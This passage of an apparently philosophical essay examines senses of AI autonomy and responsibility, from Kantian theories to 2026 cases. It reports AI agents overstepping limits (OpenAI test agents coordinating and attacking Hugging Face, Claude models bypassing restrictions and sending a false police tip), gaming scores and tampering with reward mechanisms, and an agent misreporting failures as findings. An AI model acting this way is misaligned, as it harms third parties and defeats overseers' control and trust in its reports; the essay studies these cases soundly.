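Adult humans must also pass the test, and Hew ensures they do by proposing that an adult in her right mind is one of the suppliers of her own rules. Nora's chain then runs from Nora to Nora without end. This gives the right answer but does not explain it. Like the surgeon whose brain changed according to fixed laws, Nora did not write the mechanism that forms her habits, so one of her chains would lead back to natural selection. She might still pass because natural selection isn't a human being, but that has little to do with governing herself. If doctors had designed the genes that shape how she learns, that chain would end with the doctors, even if she deliberated exactly as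 she does now.

### Autonomy as acting on coherent reasons

In a tradition that goes back to Kant, autonomy depends on an agent's reasons instead of its origins. Hooker and Kim (2019), in *Truly Autonomous Machines Are Ethical*, call behaviour autonomous if we can explain it both by its physical causes and by the agent's reasons. A hiccup has only physical causes, but when a man holds his breath to stop his hiccups, we can explain what he does by his belief that it might work as well as by biology. Both explanations can be true at once, so this kind of autonomy is compatible with determinism and avoids Tollon's objection to Johnson.

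Hooker and Kim then argue that autonomous actions can't be unethical. Reasons explain an action only if they are coherent, and a good reason for one agent must be a good reason for any other agent in the same position. Suppose a machine lies because deceiving people is convenient. If everyone lied whenever it was convenient, nobody would believe the lies, so the policy would defeat its own purpose. The machine's reasons are therefore incoherent, and its lie is not an autonomous action. Some lies pass this test. When Nazi police asked about Anne Frank's family, people in the building where the family was hiding said that they knew nothing. Even if everyone gave such answers and the police stopped believing them, the answers would still not reveal where anyone was.

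Autonomous agents also have to respect one another's plans. A robot may pull a woman out of the path of a car she hasn't seen, because she planned to cross the road if no car was coming. It may not lock someone in a cupboard to stop him from cheating on his taxes, because that would also prevent him from doing many ethical things. These principles apply equally to humans and machines, so Nora and the machine on her ward would get the same verdict if they acted on the same reasons.

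The weak point is the claim that incoherent reasons can't explain an action. A burglar who takes a television because he wants one could not accept a world in which everyone did the same, but we still understand why he took it. And if wrongdoing is never autonomous, it is hard to see why we blame the burglar for stealing more than we blame a man for hiccupping. A machine that lied to us would not be truly autonomous in Hooker and Kim's sense, but that wouldn't stop it from lying, so the theory offers less protection than the paper's title suggests.

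They admit that building a truly autonomous machine would be extremely hard. It would have to give a reason for everything it did, then work out what would happen if everybody acted on that reason. A neural network's output would not be enough by itself, because they regard it as a cause of the machine's behaviour, not a reason for it.

### Whether a Kantian may build a Kantian machine

Ryan Tonkens argued in 2009 that Kant's ethics forbids creating a machine that meets Kant's standard for a moral agent. White presents this as a dilemma in *Autonomous Reboot*. If engineers fail to give the machine rationality and freedom, it merely follows their rules and is not a moral agent. If they succeed, they violate the categorical imperative, Kant's supreme moral principle, by creating a rational being merely as a means to human ends. They would also be asking the machine to follow a moral law that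 they broke by creating it. Tonkens thinks a machine that understood this would find its own existence morally abhorrent. The machine would also deserve rights like those of a person, which he assumes its makers would not want to grant.

Makers might also be unwilling to give such a machine the freedom it would need. *What Can A Robot Teach Us about Kantian Ethics?* argues that the moral law can appear as an "ought" only to a being that can break it. A genuine moral robot would therefore have to be capable of immoral behaviour, and we could not morally want to build one.

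White replies that creating the machine need not violate the categorical imperative, as long as its makers act in good conscience and let it exist as an end in itself. He also revives Laszlo Versenyi's 1974 argument that the moral law requires us to promote moral ends and does not depend on whether a moral agent has a human body. On this view, if people can make moral robots, they may even have a duty to do so, because otherwise they would be neglecting one of their natural gifts.

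The reply works against the charge of using the machine merely as a means. A couple who have a child partly because they need help on the farm do nothing wrong by Kant's standard if they also care about what the child wants. But the makers would have to do a lot to meet that standard. A company that sold the machine and deleted it when a better model came out would hardly be treating it as an end in itself. Versenyi's duty is less convincing, since it would also seem to require people to have as many children as they could raise well.

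Engineers can avoid the dilemma by making a machine that conforms to Kant's principles without being a moral agent. Sanwoolu proposes using the categorical imperative to test the maxims, or principles of action, that guide an AI system. Hooker and Kim likewise suggest applying ethical principles to the designers of machines that are not yet autonomous. They imagine a self-driving ambulance with many narrow rules, each requiring it to use its siren on one route at one time of day when the patient is not an emergency. Each rule seems harmless because it rarely applies. But the rules all exist to save time, and if every ambulance used its siren for that, other drivers would stop giving way. Designers who saw this would delete the rules. The ambulance would then use its siren as a conscientious driver would, although only its designers would have considered the reasons for doing so.

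## Whether today's AI agents and robots are autonomous

A self-driving ambulance could reach the hospital by itself without having any view about when a siren is justified. A machine can therefore be autonomous in one sense and not in another, so we have to judge the machines of 2026 separately for each sense.

### What agents can finish by themselves

AI agents can now do a great deal from a single instruction. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Mollick (2026) describes asking Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5.2 for the most impressive thing he could share with his readers when the model launched. Without further guidance, it made a video with a twist ending, which Mollick thought showed creativity and judgement. He calls the model "almost" an artificial general intelligence, meaning an AI as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks people can do on a computer. He says "almost" because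 he thinks the model is still well behind people at important parts of many tasks.

Paying clients may be harder to satisfy. The Remote Labor Index gives AI agents real freelance projects, such as architectural designs, animations and web apps, and human judges compare the results with a professional's work. According to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, the best agent completed 2.5% of the projects acceptably when the index came out. Claude Fable 5, an older relative of Mollick's model, later completed 15.8%.

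Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, tested agents on its own staff's work. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) graded the agents by the standards Epoch applies to people, with 100% meaning that Epoch could safely hand over the task. The two leading models averaged 65% and did better at well-defined tasks such as coding than at open-ended ones. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set too low a limit on the length of other models' answers, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models. But Epoch had already dropped one task from the test, making basic charts, because Claude Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart at the first attempt, and Epoch now partly automates that task.

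Newer models did not change the overall result. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none of six models met Epoch's standard for employees on any task, though two Claude models reached a contractor's level at analysing a data centre. Fable 5.2 averaged about 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmark scores. In research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas and keep their first attempts, and they preferred their own output to better work by people.

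These failures don't show that anybody was steering the models. In the terms that Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues used for robots, the models were self-directed on Epoch's tasks but not self-sufficient. Engineering autonomy requires some of both, because it is the ability to carry out a task, and an agent that hands in unusable work has not done so.

The models' preference for their own work is a particular problem for an agent that works alone, since it has to decide when it has finished. Each time the overnight coding agent reruns the tests, it gets evidence about its repairs that does not depend on its own judgment. If the developer had instead asked it to find out why customers were leaving, it could have written a confident report with no such check on whether the report was right.

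So the coding agent is autonomous in the engineering sense when it successfully repairs tests overnight. It may not be autonomous at the customer research, even with the same permissions and the developer still absent.

### Driverless cars and the power to stop them

Waymo's cars carry passengers with nobody in the driver's seat. Fortune reported in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans...* (November 2026) that the cars give more than half a million rides a week. The company analyzed over 270 million driverless miles and found that its cars were in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers.

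On 11 November, California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways after several had entered a stretch closed for construction and one had tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo, which says nobody was hurt, then paused driverless freeway rides across the country for the second time that year. Its cars kept operating on city streets.

Engineering autonomy excludes ongoing control of a task but allows others the power to forbid it, so the cars could be autonomous even though officials and managers could remove them from the freeway. California decided where the cars could go, but no official steered them. Similarly, a court can take away a person's driving licence, but she drives by herself until it does. Only a stricter definition, such as the one in *When Intelligence Becomes Agency*, makes the cars non-autonomous because of this power, and under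 that definition they would have been non-autonomous even when they were performing at their best.

The incidents that led to the ban are better evidence against the cars' autonomy than the ban itself. A car that drives into a closed lane cannot yet handle all of freeway driving. If it needed a remote employee to tell it what to do, it would also be less independent than its empty driver's seat suggests. Waymo's cars seem to be autonomous in city driving, where they have a good safety record, but not yet reliably so at freeway construction sites.

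The software of the car near the patrol cars presumably misjudged what was happening on the road, and hardly anyone would say the car was rejecting the authority of the police. Some AI agents have done things this year that are harder to explain as misjudgements.

### Conduct that the makers did not want

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its agents could exploit software flaws. The agents were supposed to work in isolation, and some had unintentionally been given impossible tasks. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents found a way to communicate, and about 700 went on to join an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR concluded that they mainly wanted to understand how the test's automatic scoring worked so that they could get passing scores on the impossible tasks. Agents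 joined in even though they recognised that the attack was outside the scope of their work.

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes less serious cases. For instance, Claude worked around restrictions to reach data it was not supposed to have, and submitted a sensitive form on a real website. Some of the websites involved belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic found that the actions had minimal effects. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip...* (October 2026) reports that a Claude model sent the Philadelphia police a false tip through a website about unsolved murders. The police complained that Anthropic took two months to detect and report this. Nobody was controlling the model when it sent the tip, so the case is evidence of engineering autonomy, though of an unwanted kind.

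Such cases may occur because people specified the tasks badly, or because the machines pursued a goal from their instructions or training in ways that nobody wanted. The cases therefore do not by themselves show that the machines have begun to set their own goals.

Bad specification partly explains the incidents in Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), which covers four cases in which Claude gained access to other organisations' systems during tests. The testers had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected it to the real internet. An agent in this position can attack a real computer in the belief that it is simulated, because of a mistake someone else made in the setup.

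However, a model that notices signs that its actions are real should stop. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) suggests that the models may have interpreted signs of the real internet in a way that let them keep believing they were in a simulation. The company calls this motivated reasoning, and had not yet established how much the models knew. The internet connection in that case was a mistake, but in a test by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates AI models, the testers had turned on internet access deliberately. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5 went beyond the intended scope in nine of 43 runs, with effects on real people and organisations.

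Training explains more of a model's behavior. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes an experiment in which Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 flawed environments, training tasks in which models had cheated to get a reward or could have done so. The resulting model was strongly motivated to get high scores. In simulations, it was willing to attack systems outside its test area and tamper with the mechanism that rewarded it. The same model before this training and several of Anthropic's public models misbehaved less.

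The experiment shows that people can create such a motive through the training tasks they choose, without writing it down or wanting it. It does not establish what happened in OpenAI's agents, and Anthropic does not think cheating in training is the only cause of bad conduct. But the agents were seeking a passing score on a test that awarded scores, so we don't need to suppose they had invented a new goal.

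### Whether disobedience is self-government

The OpenAI incident also provides some of the best evidence for the opposite view. Besides disobeying, the agents developed norms for working together, with labels such as HOLD, VETO and STOP. One agent handed out hundreds of assignments, and others passed on parts of theirs. Some took part in experiments that could have made them fail their own tasks, because the results would help the group. If autonomy literally means giving oneself laws, these agents seem to have begun doing so.

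The agents organised themselves, and nobody designed their norms. On Boden's scales, this would count as a mechanism that arose within the system. But the norms concerned how to get passing scores, not whether passing scores were worth attacking another company. The apparent self-sacrifice is also less impressive than it sounds because, according to METR, agents that took such risks sometimes believed that the scoring program would disqualify them anyway.

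An AI agent that cheats to pass a test may be more under the control of the score than one that reports that the task is impossible. The cheating agent resembles an insurance salesman, paid for each contract, who forges customers' signatures. He goes against his employer's wishes but fully accepts its measure of success. A colleague who loses her bonus because she won't sell a policy to someone who doesn't need it governs herself more than he does, because she has asked whether the target should guide her in this case.

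An agent can obey its makers and still govern itself, so counting how often it departs from their wishes is a poor way to measure its moral autonomy.

A defender of the machines could object that this standard is unfair. Natural selection gave people sexual desire because it led to children, and people who use contraception satisfy the desire without having any. We don't conclude from the desire's evolutionary origin that they fail to govern themselves. On this view, OpenAI's agents also started with an aim that came from elsewhere, then made their own plans and knowingly crossed a limit someone else had set, which a person may do after thinking hard about it.

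This objection is right about origins, since Nora the nurse did not choose her first values either. But the couple using contraception can usually ask whether they want children and act on the answer. That ability, much more than the departure from what natural selection favoured, makes their conduct their own. The same ability would matter in the agents. An agent that knows an action is out of scope must also be able to change what it does because of that knowledge.

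### Language models and self-production

Machines do much worse by the biological standard. Barandiaran and Almendros (2024), in *Transforming Agency*, judge language models such as ChatGPT by three conditions drawn from theories that tie the mind to a living body. The last column of this table applies them to the overnight coding agent.

| Condition | What it requires | Language models | The coding agent |
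|---|---|---|---|
| Individuality | The system is a product of its own activity | Not met | Not met: a night's work leaves its parameters as they were |
| Normativity | The system generates its own norms or goals | Not met | It sets sub-goals, but the main goal comes from the developer |
| Interactional asymmetry | The system is the origin and lasting source of its dealings with its surroundings | Not fully met | Closer: one instruction leads to hours of actions that it starts itself |

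Barandiaran and Almendros conclude that ChatGPT is not an autonomous agent but something like a library that can talk. Their third condition is that a system must start and sustain its own interactions with its environment. This counts less against today's AI agents, which can work all night without a new message, than it did against a chatbot that waited for each one. But working for longer doesn't help a machine meet the individuality condition, which requires a system to be the product of its own activity.

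The whole group of OpenAI agents is a better candidate for self-production. Its organisation lasted for days while its members changed. The agent that set up its main message board had a designated successor, and established members warned newcomers away from information that they thought would disqualify them. The group was slightly like a cell, which keeps its organisation while it replaces its parts. But it didn't produce itself as a cell does, because it couldn't make new members. It grew when OpenAI launched further batches of agents, and its activity fell after many of their runs ended.

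So neither the coding agent nor the group has constitutive autonomy. Waymo's cars don't have it either, because people build, service and repair them. Lacking it would be a serious criticism of the machines only if every other sort of autonomy depended on self-production.

### Acting from one's own experience

Some philosophers want a stricter test than whether a system runs unattended. In *Artificial Agency and Large Language Models*, van Lier and Muñoz-Gil (2024) start from the idea that an agent is a system that things can be "up to". It can be up to a cat whether it pushes a glass off the table, but not whether it sheds hair. They do not require the agent to be alive or conscious, since that would make artificial agents very hard to achieve and would settle much of the dispute in advance.

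They do require its actions to be authentic, which means that what it does relates back to what it has experienced and learned as an individual. Their model has three factors that always influence an agent's actions and goals:

- its accessible history, which is what it has learned and achieved so far;
- its adaptive repertoire, which is the range of ways in which it can act;
- its external environment.

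The agent's actions and goals also change these factors. For example, a cat that enjoyed knocking over one glass may look for another, and its owner learns to put the mugs away.

This excludes some things that other accounts of autonomy include. A single-celled organism maintains itself, but van Lier and Muñoz-Gil think its reaction to light depends on what kind of organism it is rather than on its individual past. A self-driving laboratory can spend long periods without human feedback, forming hypotheses, testing them with a robot and using the results to form new ones. Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil call it autonomous only in the sense that it can keep going by itself, because people still prescribe what it does.

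They concluded in 2024 that language models were not yet agents, though a combination of existing parts might produce one. One part was an architecture by Park and colleagues, in which simulated characters remember what has happened to them and plan accordingly. The other was Coscientist, a system by Boiko and colleagues that uses a language model to plan and carry out chemistry experiments.

Coding agents that keep no record between jobs lack a past that affects how they act. Two identical ones at different companies remain interchangeable, whatever work they have done. Suppose instead that each keeps notes for a year, and one learns to avoid a piece of software that failed in March, while the other, which never encountered the fault, still uses it. Their behavior now differs because of what happened to each of them, as it would for two cats.

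Notes may not be enough, because an agent's history must also shape its goals. MENACE's beads record its past games and affect its next move, but its only goal is still to win at noughts and crosses. The coding agent's notes affect how it repairs the tests, but the developer decides that it should repair them. The agent would come closer to authenticity if a year of failures in one part of the program led it to propose rewriting that part and, once the developer agreed, to make the rewrite its own project. By this standard, today's agents are probably partway there, and giving them memory brings them closer than running them for longer does.

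### Whether agents have reasons of their own

A cat acts authentically, from its own experience, but it is not morally autonomous because it does not ask whether it should break a glass. *Constitutive Components for Human-Like Autonomous Artificial Intelligence* sets out what a machine would need to go further. If it could only perceive, remember, describe a situation and act, it would merely react. If it can also combine what it perceives and remembers to choose a suitable action, it has weak autonomy. Strong autonomy requires it to modify itself, including the goals and standards by which it evaluates its actions.

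The proposal does not require consciousness, because it concerns how a machine behaves towards others, not what goes on inside it. On this account, the coding agent has weak autonomy. It can change its plan and its notes, but the required self-modification means revising the whole way it evaluates and decides, and adjusting parameters would not be enough.

The requirement seems too weak, because a machine could meet it by replacing its goals at random. To govern itself, the machine would also need a reason to prefer the new goals.

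Rehak (2025), in *AI Narrative Breakdown*, denies that AI systems have even the beginnings of autonomy. He argues that people set a system's goals and rules, and that the system pursues those goals flexibly but has no intentions or internal representation of its situation. ChatGPT's answers vary, he says, because its developers built in randomness. When a system fails to serve its purpose, people adjust it, as they would any tool. Rehak would therefore rename autonomous driving "automated driving", and he thinks talk of independent agents diverts attention from the organisations that deploy them.

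Rehak is right about the goals people assign, and the coding agent is a good example. He is less convincing about everything else that guides a system. No one gave OpenAI's agents the goal of attacking Hugging Face. The agents also acted on a mistake about their situation. METR found that they expected the scoring program to check how they had obtained their answers, which it apparently did not do, and they put much of their effort into getting past this imaginary check. It is hard to explain this without saying that they represented their situation, because a false belief can explain what they did only if something in them played the role of a belief.

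*Artificial Persons* (2026) offers defenders of model autonomy a more promising standard, under which a system decides for itself what to value if it can articulate, defend and reasonably revise its ends. Language models are good at articulating and defending positions. A current model can, for example, explain why deleting a failing test is dishonest, answer objections and admit when one is sound. This is a strong argument for moral autonomy only if the reasons a model gives are the ones that guide it, and we cannot assume that they are.

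The UK AI Security Institute tested something close to this assumption in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026), which replayed the scenario in which Claude Mythos 5 had gone beyond its task. Telling the model that its target was a real, unrelated person did not measurably reduce how often it attacked, even though the model often said, when asked separately, that such an attack would be harmful.

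People also act against their better judgement. Someone who smokes despite knowing that it is harmful governs herself less well in that part of her life, but she does not lose all her moral autonomy. Likewise, one scenario cannot show that a model's reasons never guide it. The institute found that newer Claude models attacked less, which might mean that their conduct matched their judgements more closely. But these models also said more often that they were being tested, so they may have held back partly because they suspected a test.

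On this evidence, the overnight coding agent is not morally autonomous. It takes on the repair because the developer asked for it, and if it leaves a failing test alone, that could be a trained habit rather than a judgement. The developer could check by giving it a test that is out of date. An agent with reasons of its own should be able to recognise that deleting this test would be honest, explain how it differs from a test that should stay, and act accordingly, even with no sign that anyone will look. If it did this reliably in cases unlike those in its training, it would have a fair claim to some moral autonomy, even though its makers had taught it to care about honesty.

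## What calling a machine autonomous does to responsibility

Calling a machine autonomous can be true and still mislead people about who is responsible for what it does. The overnight coding agent is autonomous in the engineering sense when it repairs the tests, but a manager who hears the word may conclude that the agent is to blame for whatever it broke, or that nobody is. Some critics would therefore avoid the word even where it is accurate.

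### Two complaints about the word

In *Reframing AI Discourse*, Johnson and Verdicchio (2017) accept that machines can be autonomous in a limited sense. On their definition, an autonomous machine's course of action depends on conditions it meets while running, and no person intervenes during the run. They imagine a program that buys shares in the best company on a market. If two companies tie, one version asks its user to choose, while another picks by a rule or the equivalent of a coin toss. The second version is more autonomous. A program that prints the first hundred prime numbers also needs no help, but it is only automated. Tollon's objection about preparation does not affect their definition.

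Johnson and Verdicchio argue that non-experts who hear a machine called autonomous imagine something that has free will and its own interests, and that programming cannot control. They call this mistake confusion about autonomy. They also accuse AI researchers and commentators of "sociotechnical blindness", or overlooking the people who fund, build, launch, monitor and maintain a machine.

Johnson and Verdicchio find both faults in a story by the AI researcher Steve Omohundro, in which a chess-playing robot kills someone who tries to unplug it, because it could not play chess if switched off. They reply that a chess robot only has to move pieces. If it could kill, somebody must have given it the sensors, mechanical parts and software to do so, and whoever released it would be responsible.

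The reply is less reassuring about AI agents than about chess robots. A person who lets a coding agent run commands on a networked computer has not limited it to a short list of moves, because the agent can use the same ability to rerun a test or to break into another company's servers. In 2017 Johnson and Verdicchio pointed out that a Microsoft chatbot that had picked up racial slurs from Twitter users had not learned new kinds of action, such as using internet banking. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 show that such limits now rule out much less. But Johnson and Verdicchio's point about responsibility still holds, since people gave those agents their abilities and decided how closely to watch them.

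Johnson and Verdicchio propose calling the program or robot alone a "computational artefact" and using "AI system" for the artefact together with the people and institutions that make it useful. The overnight coding agent would be an artefact, and the AI system would also include its makers, the developer and the team's rules about approvals. On these definitions, an artefact can be autonomous, but an AI system can never be independent of people, because people are part of it.

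This distinction is useful, but the labels may also cause confusion. The EU's AI Act uses "AI system" for the machine alone, so a lawyer and a philosopher could easily misunderstand each other. Johnson and Verdicchio do better when they describe AI research as designing artefacts that can achieve a goal even though no programmer has fully specified their course of action. This description gives the relevant fact without suggesting free will.

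### How developers build autonomy into military robots

Military robots raise the same problem in a more serious form. In *Responsibility practices in robotic warfare*, Johnson and Noorman (2014) argue that holding humans responsible for what an autonomous robot does may seem wrong at first glance, but only if we treat autonomy as a black box and don't examine what is inside it.

The behaviour of a machine called autonomous usually depends on decisions that people have made. In 2012 a task force of the US Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, defined autonomy as a capability that lets a system's action be automatic or "within programmed boundaries, 'self-governing'". Somebody has to set those boundaries, which for a patrol robot might include the area it may enter, the objects it may treat as targets and the conditions under which it must return to base. We can then ask who chose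 the robot's boundaries, who tested them and who decided to launch it, instead of asking whether the robot could be guilty of a crime.

*Responsibility practices and unmanned military technologies* (2013) adds that the technology doesn't settle these questions. How far people will be considered responsible for a robot depends on continuing negotiations among those involved, both about what the robot should do and about how to assign responsibility. This is a plausible prediction, but it doesn't tell us who ought to be responsible. A negotiation among generals, manufacturers and junior operators could easily end with the operators taking the blame for other people's decisions.

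### From autonomy to a responsibility gap

In *Killer Robots* (2007), the philosopher Robert Sparrow argues that some machines would leave nobody to blame. He writes that "autonomy and moral responsibility go hand in hand". An autonomous agent's actions originate in the agent and reflect its own ends, he argues, so nobody else can be responsible for them.

He imagines an aircraft, controlled by an advanced AI, that deliberately bombs soldiers who have laid down their weapons. It makes no targeting error. It may have calculated that guarding prisoners would cost too much. A human pilot who did this would face trial for a war crime, so Sparrow considers whom we could try instead:

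- The programmers may have warned the army that the machine could attack the wrong targets. In any case, a machine that learns from experience can make choices they neither predicted nor encouraged. Blaming them would be like blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home.
- The commanding officer accepts a risk by sending the machine into battle, as an officer does when firing artillery that may miss. But a shell does not choose its target. If the machine really does, Sparrow thinks it unfair to hold the officer responsible for the choice.
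- The machine itself would have to be capable of being punished. That requires suffering of a kind that would make us feel we owed it something if it turned out to be innocent, and Sparrow doubts that machines will ever suffer in this way.

If none of them is responsible, there is a responsibility gap. Sparrow holds that a war can be just only if someone can be held responsible for the people killed in it, and concludes that it would be wrong to use these weapons at all.

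That conclusion seems to put the blame on whoever used the weapons anyway. Sparrow could answer that blame for deploying a weapon differs from blame for a particular massacre. He compares the weapons to child soldiers, who make real choices but are too young to answer for them. A commander who sends children into battle does something terrible, yet he may not control whom they shoot. The distinction is fair, but it makes the responsibility gap much smaller. The officer who deployed the weapon would still be guilty of a serious wrong, and the doubt would be whether that wrong includes each death.

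Other philosophers reject the assumption that people are responsible only for what they can control. Johnson (2014), in *Technology with No Human Responsibility?*, reviews several of their proposals. One group points to strict liability, under which a company must pay for certain harms whether or not it could have prevented them. Another holds that answering for dangerous products is part of an engineer's professional duty. Strict liability would compensate victims, but it would not satisfy Sparrow, because a company that pays without having done anything wrong is not to blame for a war crime. Professional duty comes closer, since an engineer who neglects it has done something wrong.

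### Tollon's drone

Tollon reads Sparrow as claiming that any autonomous system would be morally responsible for harm it caused, and offers a counterexample. In it, a military drone flies by itself to a location that someone chose before take-off and carries out a strike, but the people there turn out to be civilians. Tollon says that we would not hold the drone responsible, because the harm came from a human mistake. He concludes that we should distinguish autonomy from responsibility.

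The example shows that a machine can run by itself without being to blame, and that a human can be to blame for what such a machine does. So a company can't excuse itself just by saying "our agent did it on its own."

It does not refute Sparrow, who had already excluded such weapons from his argument. He says that "autonomous" sometimes means only that a weapon is "fire and forget", able to find its way to a target without immediate human control, and that these weapons raise no ethical questions beyond those of other long-range weapons. He is concerned with machines that choose their targets for reasons of their own. He thinks that nobody, including the machine itself, would be responsible for what such a machine did.

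The drone would test Sparrow's claim only if it chose the target itself. Suppose it had learned on earlier missions to treat any line of lorries as a military convoy, and it destroyed a wedding party. Nobody typed in a wrong location, but we could still blame whoever put the drone into service without testing it properly. There would be a responsibility gap only if everyone had taken proper care, and then the deaths might be an accident. Sparrow accepts that accidents happen in war, but he would object to a weapon that typically causes deaths of this kind. That tendency is a strong reason not to build one.

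### How people assign blame and credit

People might blame a machine more, and its makers less, when they think it acts by itself. Carro and Lagnado (2026) tested how people judge such cases in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*. In the main comparison, about 160 participants from the UK and the US each read one of three versions of a story in which an AI obtains money by hacking bank accounts. They then rated the AI and its user on scales from 0 to 100.

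| Version of the story | Blame: AI | Blame: user | Cause: AI | Cause: user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The user tells the AI to make money by hacking | 47.4 | 86.7 | 62.2 | 82.0 |
| The user asks for money, and the AI chooses hacking | 73.7 | 49.7 | 79.5 | 50.9 |
| The AI chooses both the goal and the hacking | 73.2 | 49.4 | 78.1 | 48.0 |

The AI gets more blame, and the user less, once the AI chooses the method. Carro and Lagnado suggest that autonomy causes this shift. But the user also orders a crime in the first version and makes an innocent request in the second. Participants therefore had good reason to blame the second user less, even if they gave no thought to the AI's autonomy.

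The second and third versions make a cleaner comparison, because the user is innocent in both but the AI has much more independence in the third. The ratings barely change between them, so in this study, giving the AI its own goal as well as its own method made no clear difference to anyone's share of the blame.

Another experiment, with 160 participants, swapped the roles. When an AI asked a person to make money and the person chose to hack, participants rated the person's blame at about 94 on average, compared with about 74 for an AI that made the same choice. Participants apparently did not treat the AI just like a human, which is some evidence that they did not have the confusion that worries Johnson and Verdicchio.

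Their worry about overlooked people has more support. The early versions of the story did not mention the company that developed the AI, and participants could not rate the company. When Carro and Lagnado added a developer who had skipped safety tests or ignored the results, participants judged the developer to be a major cause. Their ratings of the user fell, while their ratings of the AI hardly changed. Someone who hears only about a user and an autonomous agent may therefore assign too much responsibility to the user.

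These experiments changed what the AI did. To find out what a description does, one has to keep the machine's behaviour the same and change only the account of it. Gary (2014), in *Adults' Attributions of Psychological Agency, Credit, and Fairness*, did this with a humanoid robot called Robovie. Eighty adults watched the same four-minute video, in which the robot encouraged a man called Matt as he designed a Zen rock garden. Half had read that Robovie spoke, moved and made eye contact by itself while an experimenter in a hidden room looked after the recording. The others had read that the hidden experimenter controlled the robot. In reality, people had been controlling it throughout. Participants gave these average ratings on scales from 0 to 6:

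| What participants rated | Told that the robot acted by itself | Told that a person controlled it |
|---|---|---|
| The robot's agency, such as its ability to think and plan | 2.95 | 1.38 |
| Credit for ideas: the robot | 3.05 | 1.33 |
| Credit for ideas: the hidden experimenter | 0.88 | 4.05 |
| Credit for ideas: the robot's designer | 3.98 | 2.75 |

The account alone more than doubled the credit participants gave the robot. It seems to have done so by changing what they believed about the robot's mind, since it had no significant further effect on credit once Gary controlled for the agency ratings. The share of participants who would put Robovie's name on an award for the garden also rose, from 22.5% to 52.5%.

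However, describing the robot as self-directed raised the designer's credit along with the robot's. If the description had made people forget the robot's makers, the designer's credit should have fallen. It was the hidden experimenter who lost credit. Participants' judgments were sensible given what they had been told, which falsely implied that the experimenter had contributed nothing.

Gary measured credit, and people may be less generous with designers when they assign blame. Her two groups also believed different things about who was controlling the robot, so they differed in more than the word they read. Neither study shows the effect of the word "autonomous" by itself. That would take an experiment in which everyone learned the same facts about control, but half read "autonomous" and half read "automated".

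### California's ban on blaming the machine

Legislators in California have tried to stop defendants from using a machine's autonomy as an excuse. Section 1714.46 of the California Civil Code, which they passed as Assembly Bill 316, applies to civil suits against anyone who developed, modified or used an AI that allegedly harmed the plaintiff. The defendant may not argue that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". The prohibition took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the law firm Baker Botts, which calls it "narrow but targeted".

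The section prevents the defendant from using an AI's autonomy as a defence, but it does not deny that machines are autonomous. It defines artificial intelligence as a machine-based system that "varies in its level of autonomy", and it leaves open how autonomous any particular AI was. The law often treats human employees similarly. A delivery company generally can't avoid paying for a crash by arguing that its driver chose to speed, but this doesn't imply that drivers make no choices.

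A company can still present evidence about causation, foreseeability and the fault of other people, so the section does not make every defendant liable. According to the California Senate's analysis, amendments in September 2025 clarified which defences and evidence remain available. A company may not argue that its agent did the damage autonomously, but it may make the similar argument that no reasonable company could have foreseen what the agent would do. The permitted argument at least directs attention to what the company knew and how it tested the agent.

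Foreseeability is central to the suit California filed against OpenAI on 16 November 2026 over the attack on Hugging Face. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* describes hundreds of "autonomous AI agents" and, in the same paragraph, calls the attack "entirely foreseeable". It alleges that OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight, and that in the preceding weeks the company ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped. *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the state also alleges company officials told it they had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing.

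The complaint also states that the models "do not behave predictably". This is consistent with calling the attack foreseeable, since a zoo that leaves a tiger's cage open can foresee an attack without being able to predict whom the tiger will bite. Sparrow argued that the less programmers can predict a machine's choices, the less we can hold them responsible. If the state's allegations are true, unpredictability made OpenAI more responsible, because OpenAI knew about it and so had more reason to keep watch.

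Attorney General Rob Bonta said at a press conference, "I reject the notion that we can pass off the blame to machines" (Wells, 2026, *California AG Accuses OpenAI of Misleading and Endangering the Public*). OpenAI's public reply did not blame the machines either. The company said that the suit appears to single it out over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified (Bot Mutiny, 2026, *California Sues OpenAI Over Hugging Face Attack*). Other labs' difficulties might show that the problem is hard to solve, but they would also make it harder to claim that nobody foresaw it.

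### Reasons to keep the word

Clement Delangue, the chief executive of Hugging Face, called it "mind-blowing that all of this happened autonomously", according to KQED, a San Francisco broadcaster. He and Bonta can both be right. Delangue's remark also conveys that nobody was directing the attack while it happened, which a list of the responsible people would leave out. Hugging Face detected and shut down the intrusion days before OpenAI connected it to its own tests.

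Calling a machine "autonomous" can be a useful warning. Johnson and Verdicchio themselves argue that people pay less attention to a machine that needs less help, and so find it harder to predict. A hospital should know this before it installs such a machine, so that it can decide who will check the machine's work. "Automated" would be a poor substitute, because it suggests that someone has already fixed the steps. "Computational artefact" is too broad, because it covers a program that prints prime numbers as well as an agent that can break into a server.

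Leaving the word out can mislead people too. Sparrow describes a fighter pilot whose computer interprets the radar and marks each aircraft as friend or foe. The pilot decides when to fire, so few people would call the weapon autonomous. But if the computer marks a friendly aircraft as a foe, the pilot may kill its crew because of the computer's judgement.

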